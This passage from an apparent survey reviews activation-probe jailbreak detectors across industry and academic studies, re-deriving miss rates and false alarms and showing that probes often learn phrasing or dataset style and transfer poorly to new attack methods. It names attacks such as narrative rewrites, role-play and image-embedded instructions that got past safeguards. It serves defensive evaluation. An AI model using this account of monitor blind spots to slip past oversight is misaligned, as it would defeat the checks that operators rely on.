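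| Use of the harm check | What 42.46% measures | Miss rate on successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Removed failed rewrites before the test | Share of successful jailbreaks missed | 42.46% |
| Formed part of each detector's score | Share of all rewrites that were missed and drew a harmful answer | 42% to 51% |
| Applied only while developing the rewriting method | Share of all rewrites missed, whether or not they worked | Unknown |

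The range in the second row comes from another result in the study. With a different threshold, the mean-pooled probe missed 83.06% of the rewrites. If only harmful answers counted as misses, at least 83.06% of the rewrites must have produced harmful answers, and 42.46 divided by 83.06 is about 51%.

The selected probe's miss rates correspond to 37 of 431 plain attacks and 183 of 431 rewrites, and nearly all the other detectors' rates also fit a total of 431. This suggests that each plain attack had one rewrite and that the researchers removed no rewrites, although the study elsewhere lists 918 plain attacks in the test set. If so, the first row is unlikely unless every rewrite happened to work.

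Appendix H gives success rates for the rewriting method, which rose from 20% to 26% after the researchers improved its instructions. Those rates come from experiments on 100 requests and include only attacks that also got past a monitor the appendix doesn't name, so we can't use them to work out how many of the 431 rewrites drew harmful answers. The third row seems most likely, because the table's columns are labeled as false negative rates, which normally include every missed attack. In that case, the selected probe's miss rate on successful rewrites could be well above or below 42.46%.

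The researchers call this test set "adaptive red teaming", but it is closer to a static test because each rewrite was a single attempt made without feedback from the detectors in the table. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

### Fewer misses at the cost of false alarms

The moving-average linear probe, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, missed 14.15% of the rewrites, the lowest rate in the table above. It also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security (about 46 of 61), while the selected probe flagged about 7. A detector that flags most security conversations will catch most attacks, however well disguised, but security professionals could hardly use a service that acted on its flags.

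Another design was trained as an ordinary attention probe but used single-token maximums in testing. It missed 3.94% of the rewrites and 0.8% of the published jailbreaks. But it also flagged 70.49% of the harmless security conversations and 43.97% of harmless long prompts. The rule for setting thresholds did not prevent these false positives because the validation data included neither kind of harmless input.

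The study also reports results under an earlier weighting, which show the opposite trade-off. The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, so false alarms on everyday prompts counted 50 times as much as misses. They raised the weight on misses after seeing extremely high miss rates.

| Selected probe | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
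| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Plain attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Narrative rewrites missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The change would reduce false alarms on a million everyday prompts from about 7,000 to 2,100, but it also makes the probe miss more than two thirds of the rewrites. In its static test, Anthropic limited its probe to flagging 0.1% of ordinary conversations. At that limit, the Gemini probe would probably miss more than 70% of the rewrites. However, the two developers used different harmless data, and the everyday prompts in Google's test were all about coding, which is closer to cybersecurity than most conversations are.

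### Passing uncertain prompts to a text classifier

Google also combined the selected probe with a text classifier, using two thresholds on the probe's score. The system lets a prompt through if its score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and uses the text classifier's decision for anything in between. Anthropic's system, by contrast, never flags an exchange on the probe's score alone.

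Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the lowest combined error. A cheaper setting had a lower error than running Flash on every prompt, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

Kramár and colleagues don't report how many of the narrative rewrites the probe and text classifier missed when combined. The classifier could catch only those that the probe scored above the lower threshold. It would also miss some of these, since it missed 20.65% of the rewrites when it read all of them. They report that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they give no results from that deployment.

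### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI researchers were studying similar detectors by April 2025. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes "prompted probing", which uses a prompt to tell the model what to look for before a linear probe reads its activations, as Anthropic's suffix probe does.

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced what it calls activation classifiers on two of its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), one of their two uses is to monitor the model's answers in higher-risk settings as it writes them. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check to determine whether to block it or let it continue. The pause reduces the problem of late flags.

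Activation classifiers also help OpenAI sort all conversations by topic. If an activation or text classifier flags a message as related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity risks, the system passes it to a reasoning model, which checks the content against OpenAI's policy and blocks high-risk responses.

OpenAI reports that this sorting and review system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases in a difficult test set. The set mixed borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic with cases from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. Experts validated the examples, but in the card OpenAI doesn't describe them as successful jailbreaks or give a false-positive rate alongside these figures.

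It also doesn't give a separate figure for the activation classifiers. The reasoning model blocked 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, so the sorting stage must have passed on at least that many. But a flag from any one classifier was enough to pass a case on, so in principle the text classifiers could have found all of them.

One result in the system card comes closer to a miss rate on working attacks. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, an attacker using it completed 83.0% of the tasks, close to the 83.6% Sol completed without the jailbreak. With all safeguards on, the attacker completed 10.0%. If the model would otherwise have done the same work in both runs, the safeguards failed to stop about 12% of the successful attacks (10 divided by 83).

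That 12% is for the whole set of safeguards. It also covers tasks with up to hundreds of steps, which gave the detectors many chances to flag something. OpenAI then added protections against this jailbreak, and its success rate dropped to 0%. The 0% is much weaker evidence about new attacks, because the developers had already studied this one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as developing exploits. AISI had more information than an ordinary attacker, including live feedback from the classifiers and the reasoning model's chain of thought. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

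These attacks got past the safeguards as a whole, but the system card doesn't identify which part failed. An activation classifier may have missed the attack, or it may have flagged the attack correctly and the reasoning model then judged the content acceptable. Only the first case would count as a miss by the classifier.

OpenAI kept the same design for its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, again reports the monitoring system's end-to-end performance. Four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak that met the card's criteria, which required an attack to get past OpenAI's policies while preserving the model's abilities. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

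In a separate biology test by SecureBio, an outside evaluator, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that should be refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. The refusals include blocked answers and answers that a panel of models judged to have avoided the question, so the result reflects both the model's training and its detectors.

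OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. These figures measure the model's own refusals. The remaining 8.5% would be a good test of the activation classifiers, once a judge had confirmed which answers were harmful, but the document gives no detection rate for those requests.

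## Academic detectors on published jailbreak collections

Academic researchers usually test detectors on open models with published jailbreaks. Few papers report a separate detection rate for the prompts that worked on the protected model, although researchers could identify these by running each prompt on it. Three papers give attack success rates with and without a defense, or the reduction between them. From these we can estimate that EEG-Defender misses about 15% of successful jailbreaks, JBShield at most about 3%, and Hidden State Filtering 1% to 3%. However, EEG-Defender and JBShield did much worse when other researchers re-ran them on new data, and Hidden State Filtering depended heavily on one setting.

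### EEG-Defender: a vote among the early layers

*EEG-Defender* (Zhao, Dou and Huang, 2024) starts from the idea that a jailbreak prompt looks harmful in a model's early and middle layers and moves towards harmless prompts only in the later ones. Its detector therefore ignores the later layers.

Like Latent Guard, this detector averages activations at each layer into two centers, one for harmful prompts that the model refused and one for harmless prompts. Each early or middle layer votes for the center with the higher cosine similarity to the new prompt's activation. If the number of "harmful" votes exceeds a threshold, the system refuses the prompt before the model writes anything. Because the harmful centers come only from refused prompts, the detector has to recognize successful jailbreaks without any examples of them.

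The test used 5,082 prompts from ToxicChat, of which 384 were harmful. Llama 2 refused all but 82 of the harmful prompts, and Vicuna refused all but 244. Classifiers trained on the harmless and refused prompts recognized more than 80% of the harmful prompts that the models had not refused, at each layer up to the twelfth.

This experiment directly tests detection on requests that got past the same model's refusal. However, the researchers identified refusals only by searching for keywords, as in the Latent Guard test. Many of the prompts may also have been plain harmful requests, since Vicuna failed to refuse 64% of the harmful set. The description of the experiment doesn't include a false-positive rate.

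The main EEG-Defender experiments used ten jailbreak methods on Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. EEG-Defender reduced the attack success rate by about 85%, compared with about 50% for earlier defenses. If the models' answers were otherwise the same with and without EEG-Defender, about 15% of the jailbreaks that succeeded without it also succeeded with it.

He and colleagues found a different pattern in Llama 2 7B, where most jailbreaks looked safe in the first ten or so layers and some looked harmful by the end. The training data may explain the difference. He and colleagues trained their probes on pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, while Zhao, Dou and Huang used unrelated requests, which early layers could partly separate by wording or format. A detector that relies on wording or format may fail when the harmless prompts change.

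This may have happened when Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, re-ran EEG-Defender on Vicuna 7B. It flagged 18% of 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and 77% of harmless texts.

In their re-run, Azov and colleagues averaged the differences in distance across layers instead of counting votes, as the original did. They also computed the centers from their own validation data, in which 98% of the harmless texts came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The harmless test texts came from reading comprehension, everyday instructions and hotel reviews, some of which may differ from exam questions in ways that have nothing to do with harm. The result is good evidence that the method depends on its reference prompts, but weak evidence about how the original version would have performed.

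### JBShield: one direction for harm and another for the jailbreak

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) looks for two separate signals in a prompt, one indicating that the request is harmful and the other that something in the prompt is pushing the model to comply.

To find the harm signal, they pair harmful prompts with harmless ones at random and subtract the last-token activations at one layer:

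difference(i) = activation(harmful prompt i) − activation(harmless prompt i)

They stack these differences in a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the single direction that accounts for most of them. Because the pairs vary in topic but always contrast harmful with harmless, this direction should mostly reflect harm. Repeating the procedure with jailbreaks and plain harmful requests gives the jailbreak direction.

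The researchers check what each direction represents by finding the words in the model's vocabulary that align with it most closely. Harm directions tend to match words such as "toxic" and "danger", and jailbreak directions match words such as "sure" and "yes".

JBShield similarly compares a new prompt's activations with stored activations of harmless and harmful prompts. This gives the prompt its own harm and jailbreak directions. If both are similar enough to the stored directions, JBShield flags the prompt as a jailbreak.

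Because JBShield requires both signals, it should not flag a harmless request inside a jailbreak template, which should activate only the jailbreak signal. Doda's and Google's tests could not rule out that their detectors were flagging the templates. A plain harmful request should activate only the harm signal, so JBShield leaves it for the model to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues found that models still represent jailbreak prompts as harmful, much as they do plain harmful requests, which supports the view that harm stays readable from their activations. In their account, a jailbreak works by adding a push towards compliance that outweighs the harm signal.

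Across nine attack methods and five open models, JBShield had an average accuracy of 0.95 and an average F1 score of 0.94. Accuracy is the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that the detector classifies correctly. The F1 score also combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + attacks missed + false alarms)

Neither number is the miss rate on successful jailbreaks. Without a defense, 61% of attempts worked on average, so a test on all attempts would include many failed attempts.

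A more informative result is that JBShield lowered the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. When it flags a prompt, it strengthens the harm signal and weakens the jailbreak signal in the model's activations so that the model gives a safe answer. It doesn't alter unflagged prompts, so any jailbreak that worked without JBShield and that the detector missed should still have worked and should be part of the 2%. If both rates come from the same attempts, JBShield missed at most about 3% of the jailbreaks that worked without it (2 divided by 61).

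That average could hide a weak result on one attack method. The researchers also used 30 jailbreak prompts to calibrate the detector.

JBShield did worse when Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues re-ran it in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) while testing a competing detector. Its accuracy was 0.77 to 0.91 on four models for jailbreaks from the original PAIR study, and 0.59 to 0.75 on eight models for a larger collection that GPT-4.1 had produced by rewriting prompts.

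The accuracy and F1 scores together make it possible to work out what kinds of errors JBShield made. As a share of all test prompts,

attacks caught = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

On Vicuna 7B, JBShield had an accuracy of 0.60 and an F1 score of 0.63, so the attacks it caught made up about 34% of the test prompts. If every detector faced the same mix of prompts, the paper's scores imply that about half were harmful. JBShield therefore missed about a third of the harmful prompts and flagged nearly half of the harmless ones.

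A false-positive rate near 50% would make JBShield unusable, whatever its miss rate. But the re-run doesn't show that JBShield fails on successful jailbreaks, because the study's main text doesn't mention any check that the rewritten prompts got harmful answers. The detector may also have needed different calibration data for those prompts.

### Hidden State Filtering and the number of tokens it reads

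In *HSF* (Hidden State Filter), Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the final layer's activations for the last few tokens of the prompt. For Llama 2, they trained it on 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless requests. For Mistral, they added 750 harmful and 750 harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, which should make the classifier less likely to flag the templates themselves.

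The test used six attack methods, each on 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 judged the protected model's answers, which is a better check than searching for refusal phrases. The test included failed attacks, but the results still give an estimate of the miss rate on successful attacks.

On Llama 2 7B, 142 of the 600 attempts succeeded without a defense and 2 succeeded with HSF. On Mistral 7B, HSF reduced successful attempts from 473 to 12. If the models' answers were otherwise the same, HSF missed 1.4% of the attempts that succeeded without a defense on Llama 2 and 2.5% on Mistral.

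For comparison, the researchers tested a defense that asks the model itself whether a text is harmful. With this defense, 8 attacks still succeeded on Llama 2 and 70 on Mistral. The activation-based detector was clearly better on Mistral, but the difference on Llama 2 was small.

However, HSF's result on Llama 2 depends on reading exactly seven tokens. With any other number from one to eight, between 28 and 99 of the 600 attempts succeeded. On Mistral, between 12 and 70 succeeded. Qian and colleagues compared these settings on the same attack methods they used for their main results, so those results probably overstate how well the filter would work on new attacks.

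Some of these comparisons are also hard to explain. DeepInception succeeded on Llama 2 in 44% of attempts without the filter, but in 66% when the filter read eight tokens. A filter that only blocks answers can't make an attack more successful. The model's answers may have varied between runs, or the comparison may have counted every prompt that got past the filter as a success, even if the model refused it. Either explanation would make the estimated miss rates less certain.

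On Llama 2, 93 attacks succeeded when the filter read one token and only 2 when it read seven, but the AUROC was 0.9999 both times. Qian and colleagues claim a low false-positive rate but report only the AUROC, so we can't tell how many harmless requests the filter blocked at its threshold.

### Detectors that recognize how a jailbreak is written

A detector can learn the typical style of a jailbreak without learning anything about whether the jailbreak works. This seems especially likely for the detector in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026). *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* arranges the activations of many prompts in a three-dimensional array, with one dimension each for prompts, tokens and the numbers in each activation, and then breaks the array into 20 patterns. A small classifier uses the strength of each pattern in a prompt to decide whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

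The researchers report consistently high F1 scores on eight models, often from early layers. But three of these were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, and a fourth had been modified to remove its refusal behavior. Jailbreaks had no refusal to get past in these four models. Since the classifier still worked on them, it was probably detecting role-play, invented personas and orders to ignore the rules, which were common in the dataset.

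The 78% in the paper's abstract measures how well an intervention worked, not how often the classifier detected jailbreaks. The experiment used the version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusal. While the model was answering, the system skipped any layer that the classifier gave a high jailbreak score. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 78 then produced harmless or garbled output, as judged by a language model with manual review of unclear cases. The method also disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts.

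Kadali and Papalexakis don't report how many of the 100 jailbreak prompts produced harmful answers when no layers were skipped, so some of the 78 that produced harmless answers with layers skipped may have done so anyway. Most of the 22 that remained harmful used personas or role-play, and the researchers suggest that these prompts repeat their instructions so often that skipping a few layers isn't enough to stop them.

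FrameShield, the detector proposed by Farzam and colleagues, is designed to detect jailbreak style. It separates a request's goal from its framing, the way the request is presented. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write prompts that kept the same goal with different framings, or the same framing with different goals. They then trained a network with two outputs on the protected model's activations, so that one output would be similar for prompts with the same goal and the other for prompts with the same framing.

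FrameShield uses only the framing output. It learns the main ways this output varies across about 1,200 harmless prompts, then measures how much of a new prompt's framing output falls outside that variation. It flags prompts that score above the 95th percentile expected for harmless prompts, so it should flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

Accuracy on the collection of rewritten prompts ranged from 0.58 to 0.82 when FrameShield read the final layer, and from 0.74 to 0.94 when the researchers selected a layer for each model. The lowest accuracy, 0.58, was on Llama 2 7B, where the F1 score was 0.70. By the same calculation as for JBShield, the detector caught almost all of the harmful prompts on that model but also flagged about 80% of the harmless ones, far more than the intended 5%.

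FrameShield did better on the PAIR jailbreaks, with an accuracy between 0.84 and 0.97 on four models. Llama Guard, which reads only text, scored between 0.60 and 0.75 on three of them. FrameShield could help find people trying to jailbreak a model, but we can't estimate how many harmful answers it would prevent without knowing which prompts worked.

### SALLIE and HiddenDetect on text and images

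If a model accepts images, attackers can write harmful instructions as text in an image, as in the FigStep attack. Azov and colleagues' detector, SALLIE, handles both text and image inputs by comparing each new prompt with stored examples.

The researchers first store the last-token activations of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs. The malicious ones include jailbreaks and prompt injections. For a new input, SALLIE finds the *k* most similar stored activations at each layer and calculates

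layer score = malicious neighbors / k

SALLIE then averages the scores over a range of layers and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold. For text on Phi-3.5-vision, a small Microsoft model, SALLIE uses five neighbors, the first 16 layers and a threshold of 0.65. If all five neighbors are malicious in half of those layers and two of the five are malicious in the other half, the average is 0.7 and it flags the prompt.

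On the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, SALLIE missed 39% with Phi-3.5, 20% with Gemma 3 4B and 30% with SmolVLM2, a smaller model. On 200 FigStep images, it missed none with Phi-3.5, 24% with Gemma 3 4B and 100% with SmolVLM2. The study doesn't say whether the StrongREJECT prompts contained jailbreaks or were plain harmful requests, and it doesn't describe any check of whether the attacks worked.

The researchers compared SALLIE with GPT-4.1 Mini, which they instructed to judge whether an input was malicious. GPT-4.1 Mini missed only 7% of StrongREJECT prompts and flagged almost no harmless texts. But it missed 33% of FigStep images, all of which SALLIE caught with Phi-3.5, although SALLIE also flagged 11% of harmless images with that model. Activations may offer more of an advantage for images than for text.

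The researchers set each threshold so that SALLIE flagged at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs, but in the test it flagged 6% of harmless texts with Gemma and 11% of harmless images with Phi-3.5. Another version for Phi-3.5 that kept most settings fixed and adjusted only the threshold flagged none of the 460 harmless images and missed 2.5% of all visual attacks. The first version's additional tuning had probably fitted it too closely to the validation data.

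Azov and colleagues also re-ran HiddenDetect, a detector for vision-language models that other researchers introduced in 2025. By their account, it reads activations at several layers and scores each input by its distance from a set of harmless examples. On LLaVA 1.6 7B, it missed 17% of StrongREJECT prompts and flagged 2% of harmless texts, a better balance than EEG-Defender's in the same study.

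HiddenDetect missed all 200 FigStep images, but it also flagged none of the harmless images. The threshold may have been too high to separate any FigStep images from harmless ones, or the activations may not have contained a usable signal. The result at a single threshold can't show which explanation is right.

Repeated training runs of the same detector can give different results. Azov and colleagues ran the nearest-neighbor detector from *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* three times, changing only the random starting point. On text with Gemma, its F1 scores were 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32. A paper that reported only one of the first two runs would make the detector look more reliable than it is.

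### How much of the evidence concerns attacks that worked

The table gives the main result for each detector. The detection rate for Hidden State Filtering is calculated from attack success rates with and without the filter. The HiddenDetect results come from the re-run.

| Detector | What it reads | Protected model | Attacks | Was success verified? | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
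| EEG-Defender, single-layer classifiers | Activations in one early layer | Llama 2, Vicuna | Harmful ToxicChat prompts that the model did not refuse | On the same model, by refusal keywords only | Over 80% up to layer 12 | Unreported for this test |
| JBShield | Last token | Five open models | Nine methods | Attack success measured, 61% without a defense | Accuracy 0.95 | Combined with misses in the accuracy |
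| Hidden State Filtering | Last few tokens, final layer | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | Six methods | On the same model, by Llama Guard 3; failed attempts kept | 98.6% and 97.5% of successful attacks | Unreported |
| *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* | All tokens, one layer at a time | Eight models, four without refusal | Jailbreaks shared online | No check described for the detection test | Unreported; F1 only | Unreported |
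| FrameShield, selected layer | Framing part of the activations | Eight open models | Prompts rewritten by GPT-4.1 | No check described in the main text | Accuracy 0.74 to 0.94 | 5% intended |
| HiddenDetect | Several layers | LLaVA 1.6 7B | StrongREJECT; FigStep | No check described | 83%; 0% | Text 2%; images 0% |
| SALLIE | Last token, range of layers | Phi-3.5-vision | StrongREJECT; FigStep | No check described | 61%; 100% | Text 0.5%; images 11% |

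Hidden State Filtering provides the most direct evidence in this group, because Llama Guard 3 classified the protected model's answers and the paper gives success rates for each attack. However, Llama Guard 3 checks whether an answer is unsafe, which is a lower standard than whether it would help an attacker. The paper also gives no false-positive rate, which is a serious gap because a filter that blocked every prompt would reduce attack success to zero.

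The estimates for EEG-Defender and JBShield are also relevant because both papers measured how a defense affected attack success. Latent Guard and SALO, discussed earlier, provide further academic evidence. The results for the other four detectors mainly show how well they distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones, regardless of whether an attack worked.

### Whether a detector should flag failed attempts too

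Researchers could reasonably argue that the test should include failed attempts. Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed when the attacker sends it again. A prompt that fails on one model may also work on another.

Flags on failed attempts can also help a service identify an attacker before any attack succeeds. Suppose a detector flags half of failed attempts and no successful ones, and someone fails nine times before succeeding on the tenth. The detector would flag about four or five of the failures, so a service that suspended accounts after three flags would probably stop this person before the tenth attempt.

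This is a good reason to measure detection on failed attempts, but it doesn't justify combining that rate with the rate on successful ones. On Llama 2, 458 of the 600 attempts in the test by Qian and colleagues failed without any filter. A detector that caught all 458 and none of the other 142 would have a detection rate of 76% but block no harmful answers. On Mistral, 473 attempts succeeded, so a detector that caught only the 127 failures would have a detection rate of 21%. A useless filter can therefore score fairly well on one model and poorly on another against the same attack methods.

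The detection rates in the table also don't show whether a detector can identify attackers early, because they treat each prompt separately. Testing that would require each user's sequence of prompts, the number of flags before the first harmful answer, and the number of ordinary users who would be flagged as many times.

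## Whether detection carries over to new attack methods

A jailbreak method that newly gets past a model's refusal is often new to the detector as well, because developers tend to add known jailbreaks to the training data for both the model and the detector. The methods that still work are mostly ones that neither was trained on, so a detector's results on familiar methods are a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

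Four studies tested activation probes on inputs unlike their training data, and all four found large drops in performance. But only one checked whether the attacks had worked, and much of the test data in the others consists of plain harmful requests. The size of the drop also depends on how the new inputs differ from the training data. Google's probe missed 2.41% of one unfamiliar set of jailbreaks and 42.46% of another.

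### Predicting which attempts will succeed

Kirch and colleagues collected 10,800 attempts by sending each of 300 harmful requests once unmodified and once with each of 35 attack methods. The HarmBench judge labeled each model's own answers, so the researchers knew which attempts had worked on the model whose activations they were reading.

Their probes predicted whether an attempt would succeed, not whether a request was harmful. Each probe read the last token's activation, averaged over all layers. The researchers compared a linear probe with two non-linear ones: an MLP (a small neural network with one hidden layer) and a small transformer. They trained all three on equal numbers of successful and failed attempts.

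The probes did well on attack methods that were in the training data. The linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 137 of 152 successful attempts, a miss rate of about 10%, and wrongly predicted success for 23 of 138 failed ones.

To test detection on new methods, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful attacks and left each out of training in turn. The table gives accuracy on known methods and average accuracy on held-out ones.

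| Model | Linear: known | Linear: held-out | MLP: known | MLP: held-out | Transformer: known | Transformer: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 47% | 75% | 52% | 70% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 62% | 86% | 55% | 88% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 64% | 81% | 55% | 81% | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 79% | 87% | 74% | 88% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 41% | 81% | 51% | 79% | 48% |

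Non-linear probes did not transfer consistently better than linear ones, and results varied widely between methods. On Ministral, which had no explicit safety training, each type of probe exceeded 80% accuracy in nearly half of the tests, while on Qwen the linear probe never did.

These averages are hard to interpret because each held-out test seems to include all 300 attempts by a method, most of which failed on most models. On Llama 3.2 3B, no method worked on more than 14% of requests, so always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The linear probe averaged 64%, and most of its errors were probably failed attempts that it predicted would work.

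Accuracy doesn't determine the miss rate either. Suppose a held-out method works on 30 of 300 requests and the probe classifies 180 of the 300 attempts correctly. Those 180 could include all 30 successful attacks or none of them, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The poor transfer in predicting whether an attack succeeds doesn't show that harm detectors fail on new methods. Nearly all of these prompts contained a harmful request, whether or not the model answered it. A perfect harm detector would therefore flag both the successful and the failed attacks, and would score only 50% on a balanced test of predicting success.

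The probe results from Kirch and colleagues suggest that the activation patterns that predict a successful jailbreak differ between attack methods. This partly conflicts with Ball and colleagues' finding that subtracting one jailbreak type's average effect on activations also stopped many attacks of other types. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may share a feature their probes can't detect.

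### Probes that learn how a request is phrased

A probe can fail on unfamiliar prompts even when they aren't disguised. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the last token's activation in the final layer of each of seven models. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

They then trained the probe on harmless instructions from Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful requests, BeaverTailsEval ("BT" in the table) or ForbiddenQuestions ("FQ"), and tested it on other datasets. Each figure in the table is the share of prompts that the probe flagged.

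| Model | HarmBench (harmful): BT | HarmBench: FQ | AdvBench (harmful): BT | AdvBench: FQ | Dolly (harmless): BT | Dolly: FQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.5% | 7.5% | 34.2% | 11.9% | 15.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.5% | 0.0% | 21.7% | 1.2% | 20.8% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 7.5% | 41.7% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.4% | 14.4% | 5.4% |
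| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.5% | 0.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 30.5% | 2.0% | 43.4% | 2.3% | 16.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.0% | 2.5% | 36.2% | 6.9% | 12.4% | 5.2% |

Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of harmful HarmBench prompts in six of the seven models. Larger models did no better. A likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe could do very well in training by treating questions as harmful and instructions as harmless.

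Three further experiments examined what the probes had learned. In the first, a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar datasets, usually more than 95%. Counting words is therefore enough to pass the ordinary test, though the probes may pass it some other way.

In a second, more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions to remove the original sentence patterns, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%.

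The third used the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn instruction patterns (the typical phrasing of the harmful examples) and trigger words rather than harm. The word-replacement experiment suggests that the phrasing mattered more, since most flags remained after the harmful words were replaced.

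However, the training data for these probes included no harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so the probes could separate the two by phrasing alone. When the researchers directly asked three of the models themselves whether a prompt was harmful, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests as harmful and almost never misclassified a harmless one.

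### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Training on a single set of harmful requests is a hard test of transfer, and a developer would normally use many sets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secret passwords, and ordinary prompts.

The usual way to test a probe is to mix all the data, train on one part and test on the rest. Fomin instead used a "leave-one-dataset-out" procedure, which means training on all the datasets except one, testing on that one, and repeating until each has been the test set. Fomin merged two similar password datasets for this, which left 17 rounds.

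A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 with datasets left out. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The table shows accuracy for the six datasets that came with their own test prompts.

| Dataset | Contents | Ordinary test | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, instruction hijacking, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
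| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Overridden instructions, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Every Mosscap prompt is an attack, so every error is a miss, and the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. The two columns use different samples, but that can hardly explain so large an increase. The probe also caught only 55.8% of a set of multilingual jailbreaks, which has no test prompts of its own, when that set was left out of training.

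One explanation is that a probe can learn to recognize the dataset instead of the attack. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so identifying one of these datasets is enough to label its prompts correctly. A second classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89.1% of the time.

Fomin also looked for individual features that depended on particular datasets, using a sparse autoencoder to break up the activations. For each feature, the retention score compares its weight in the full classifier with its weight when dataset *i* is missing:

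retention = smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of (weight without dataset *i* / weight with all datasets)

A feature that keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing scores about 1. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out, so it had been useful mainly for classifying that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 scored below 0.5. But deleting those 14 lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the gap.

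Testing a detector on a dataset left out of training doesn't necessarily test it on a new attack method. Several of the datasets contain role-play jailbreaks, for example, so leaving one out removes a format and a source but may leave the method in the training data. When Fomin left out both datasets in the jailbreak category at once, accuracy on them fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%, possibly because other datasets still contained similar attacks.

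Text classifiers also missed many of these jailbreaks. The probe caught 59.5% of the jailbreak category at a threshold that flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard caught 28.9% and flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard did better on plain harmful requests, catching 97.4% compared with the probe's 64.7%. Fomin didn't check whether any of the attacks produced a harmful answer.

### Removing the words that give a request away

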